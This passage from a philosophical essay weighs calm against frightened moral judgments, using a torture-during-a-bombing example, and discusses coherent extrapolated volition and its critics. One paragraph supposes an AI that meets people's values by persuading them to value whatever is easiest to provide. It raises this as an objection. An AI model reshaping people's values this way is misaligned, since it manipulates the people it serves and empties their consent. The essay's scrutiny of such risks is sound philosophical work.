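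But calm people often misjudge how they will feel and act under pressure, as did the students who agreed to tell a funny story. Rawls's conditions can therefore conflict. In an ordinary year Ruth is composed enough to judge well but may know little about what a siege or a bombing is like, while a resident living through one knows what it is like but lacks the composure. The problem is clear in ideal-adviser theories, which require a person's informed self to imagine her situation, and so to know how terror feels without being swayed by it.

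Waiting until the danger has passed doesn't fully solve this, since Loewenstein thinks people gradually forget how strongly states like fear affected them. If we discard what people said while frightened, we lose the only first-hand evidence from the time.

Some critics of Rawls's method, and some of its defenders, object to discarding judgments in advance. Joseph Raz, one of the critics, argued that leaving out some of a person's moral judgments is self-defeating if the aim is to describe her moral capacity. Carl Knight pointed out that the filter can make distortions worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man on the far right who feels a faint, unsure pull towards equality. A rule against hesitant judgments would remove the only ones that could have corrected him. The rule against upset judgments could do the same. A man who has never cared about the migrants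 in his town might spend a night on a roof with a migrant family during a flood and feel that he has to share his food with them. He would be as frightened as Ruth was, but his judgment would be better than any he made before the flood.

*Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without the filter. People can still reject a judgment later, once they have a theory of how fear affects judgment. The philosopher David Lewis similarly thought that we haven't reached an equilibrium if our theories disagree with what we can't help thinking outside the philosophy room. A theory of torture that Ruth can believe only while nobody is threatening her would fail his test.

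The theory that fear corrupts judgment also needs some support besides the judgments it helps to assess. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, required this of any background theory. If our only reason for believing the theory is that frightened people accept torture, we can't use it to dismiss what they say about torture. The experiments provide some independent evidence, but their results are mixed, since fear may have helped the students who watched a horror film to predict their own behaviour.

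The problem is deeper for anyone who thinks that right and wrong depend on how people respond to things. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that philosophers who hold this view rarely count all our actual responses, and give some of them special status. We trust a clear view of a thermometer over a blurred one because there is a temperature to check against. If values depend on our responses, no separate fact can show that the calm ones are more accurate. We could say that people themselves would rather follow their calm judgments, but they usually say so when they are calm, and on the day of the bomb Ruth might well have called her earlier self naive.

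It seems best to keep both the judgments people make in emergencies and those they make in ordinary times, and to use them for different purposes. What people say during an emergency is good evidence of what the emergency is like and what they can bear. It is much worse evidence of how to treat prisoners or strangers, because fear makes people overlook them. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did something similar in ordinary times when they interviewed disadvantaged people, and those who provide services for them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. A town could interview people during a flood and again a year later, and keep both sets of answers.

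Yudkowsky thinks people are bad at extrapolating what others would want, and much too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He therefore thinks a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, and should accept the friend's decision if the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. A minister who announces what frightened citizens would want if they were calmer, or what calm citizens would want if they understood the danger, deserves the same suspicion.

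### Whether reflection would lead to agreement

Even if everyone agreed on which judgments to start from, they might reach different conclusions. Rawls accepted that the principles a person settled on could depend on her starting judgments and the course of her reflection, but he left the question aside. The order in which people consider cases can change their verdicts, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that training in philosophy doesn't prevent this.

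The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends Rawls's method in cases where two people use it and reach different conclusions. They can go back to where they diverged and check whether either of them made a mistake. If neither did, both views may be equally justified, and Scanlon doesn't think saying so is relativist. This is a reasonable answer for two philosophers, who can go on disagreeing, but it doesn't settle which rule to choose when everyone has to follow the same one, as the police do.

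Ideal advisers face the same problem within a single life. David Sobel pointed out that a person's outlook changes over the years, so she has many possible informed selves, who may give conflicting advice. Ruth at twenty, Ruth at sixty and Ruth on the day of the bomb would each have an adviser. Giving the three advisers the same facts would remove any disagreement that came from ignorance, but they might still care about different things.

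Connie Rosati doubted whether an informed self has any authority over the actual person. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, she argued that these accounts identify a person with her current motives, although the person may hold ideals that conflict with them. Ruth, for example, might be vengeful and wish she weren't. Beaulieu replies that Ruth's ideals are among her motives. Yudkowsky's third change makes a similar allowance. But somebody still has to decide how much Ruth's wish to be forgiving counts against her wish for revenge.

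We also have to choose a method of reflection. If we use Ruth's present opinions to decide what counts as good reflection, we may build in the mistakes that reflection was supposed to remove. If we use her improved opinions, we need to know how to improve them before we can start. The more we improve them, the more they may look to the actual Ruth like a stranger's opinions, and the less reason she may have to trust them.

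Another objection is that people's values can change in response to whoever is trying to follow them. An AI meant to give people what they value could succeed by persuading them to value whatever is easiest to provide. Its designers could tell it to use the values people held before it existed, but those people would have had no considered views about later inventions. Averaging people's values over several decades would only slow the drift. The AI also couldn't easily predict how people would have developed, because that would depend partly on its own actions, and small differences can grow into large ones across a whole culture. Yudkowsky conceded that social life is probably too complicated to predict in full. In his scheme, whatever the AI can't predict counts as spread, which weakens its case for acting.

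In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the expectation of agreement. They say that Yudkowsky and others picture a society where people share a deep objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and disagree only because they misunderstand it. Leibo and colleagues think people have conflicts that "cannot be argued away", and that societies survive because they have ways of settling them. They suspect that pursuing a common objective could end with one group imposing its values on the others.

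This is a strong argument against expecting everyone to agree eventually. It is weaker against Yudkowsky's procedure, in which the AI acts only where volitions cohere and leaves options open where they don't. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also argues that the proposal requires only an outcome that everyone finds acceptable, not complete agreement. Whether such an outcome exists depends on how much there is to share. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but they may be unable to avoid conflict if there is only one. By that reasoning, coherence should shrink in a famine even if nobody's values change.

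De Font-Reaulx (2025) is more hopeful. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, he argues that people value most things as means to something more basic, so we can infer values they have never expressed. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. Many AI researchers assume instead that human values are too messy for anyone to predict what a person would want in a new situation.

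He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is what o is worth in itself and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that o makes, in the person's own estimation, to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. His example is a woman called Miriam, who values a vaccination only because it makes her less likely to get flu. To put invented numbers on it, suppose she counts having flu as −100 and not having it as 0, and believes that her chance of catching it is 10% with the vaccine and 40% without. The vaccination is then worth

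(0.1 × −100) − (0.4 × −100) = 30

to her. If she comes to believe in an epidemic that the chances are 20% and 80%, it is worth −20 − (−80) = 60. She wants the vaccine twice as much, though she minds flu no more than before. Somebody who knew how much she minded flu and what she believed about her chances could have predicted this without ever having seen her in an epidemic.

De Font-Reaulx concludes from this that an AI should easily be able to infer that people would want to avoid an unprecedented catastrophe. That seems right, and it is a good answer to the idea that ordinary values are no guide at all to emergencies. This kind of inference is less helpful for trade-offs. Because Ruth values her neighbours' lives, we can infer that she wants the police to find the second bomb. To infer whether she would accept torture as the means, we would need to know how much weight she gives to the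 prisoner, and fear may change that.

The argument also doesn't settle whether to use a person's calm or frightened judgments. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it, and Ruth would be terrified if she encountered a bombing. He discusses false beliefs through the example of a man who smokes because he wrongly thinks it harmless, but doesn't decide whether an AI should help the man smoke.

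If we combine his argument with Yudkowsky's rule, an AI could probably find a good deal of coherence about which disasters to prevent, but much less about what people should give up to prevent them. In an emergency, it might often have to leave the question of sacrifices undecided, call a programmer or shut itself down. That may be the right policy for a machine powerful enough to make permanent mistakes, but a town council facing a flood has to make decisions before the water goes down.
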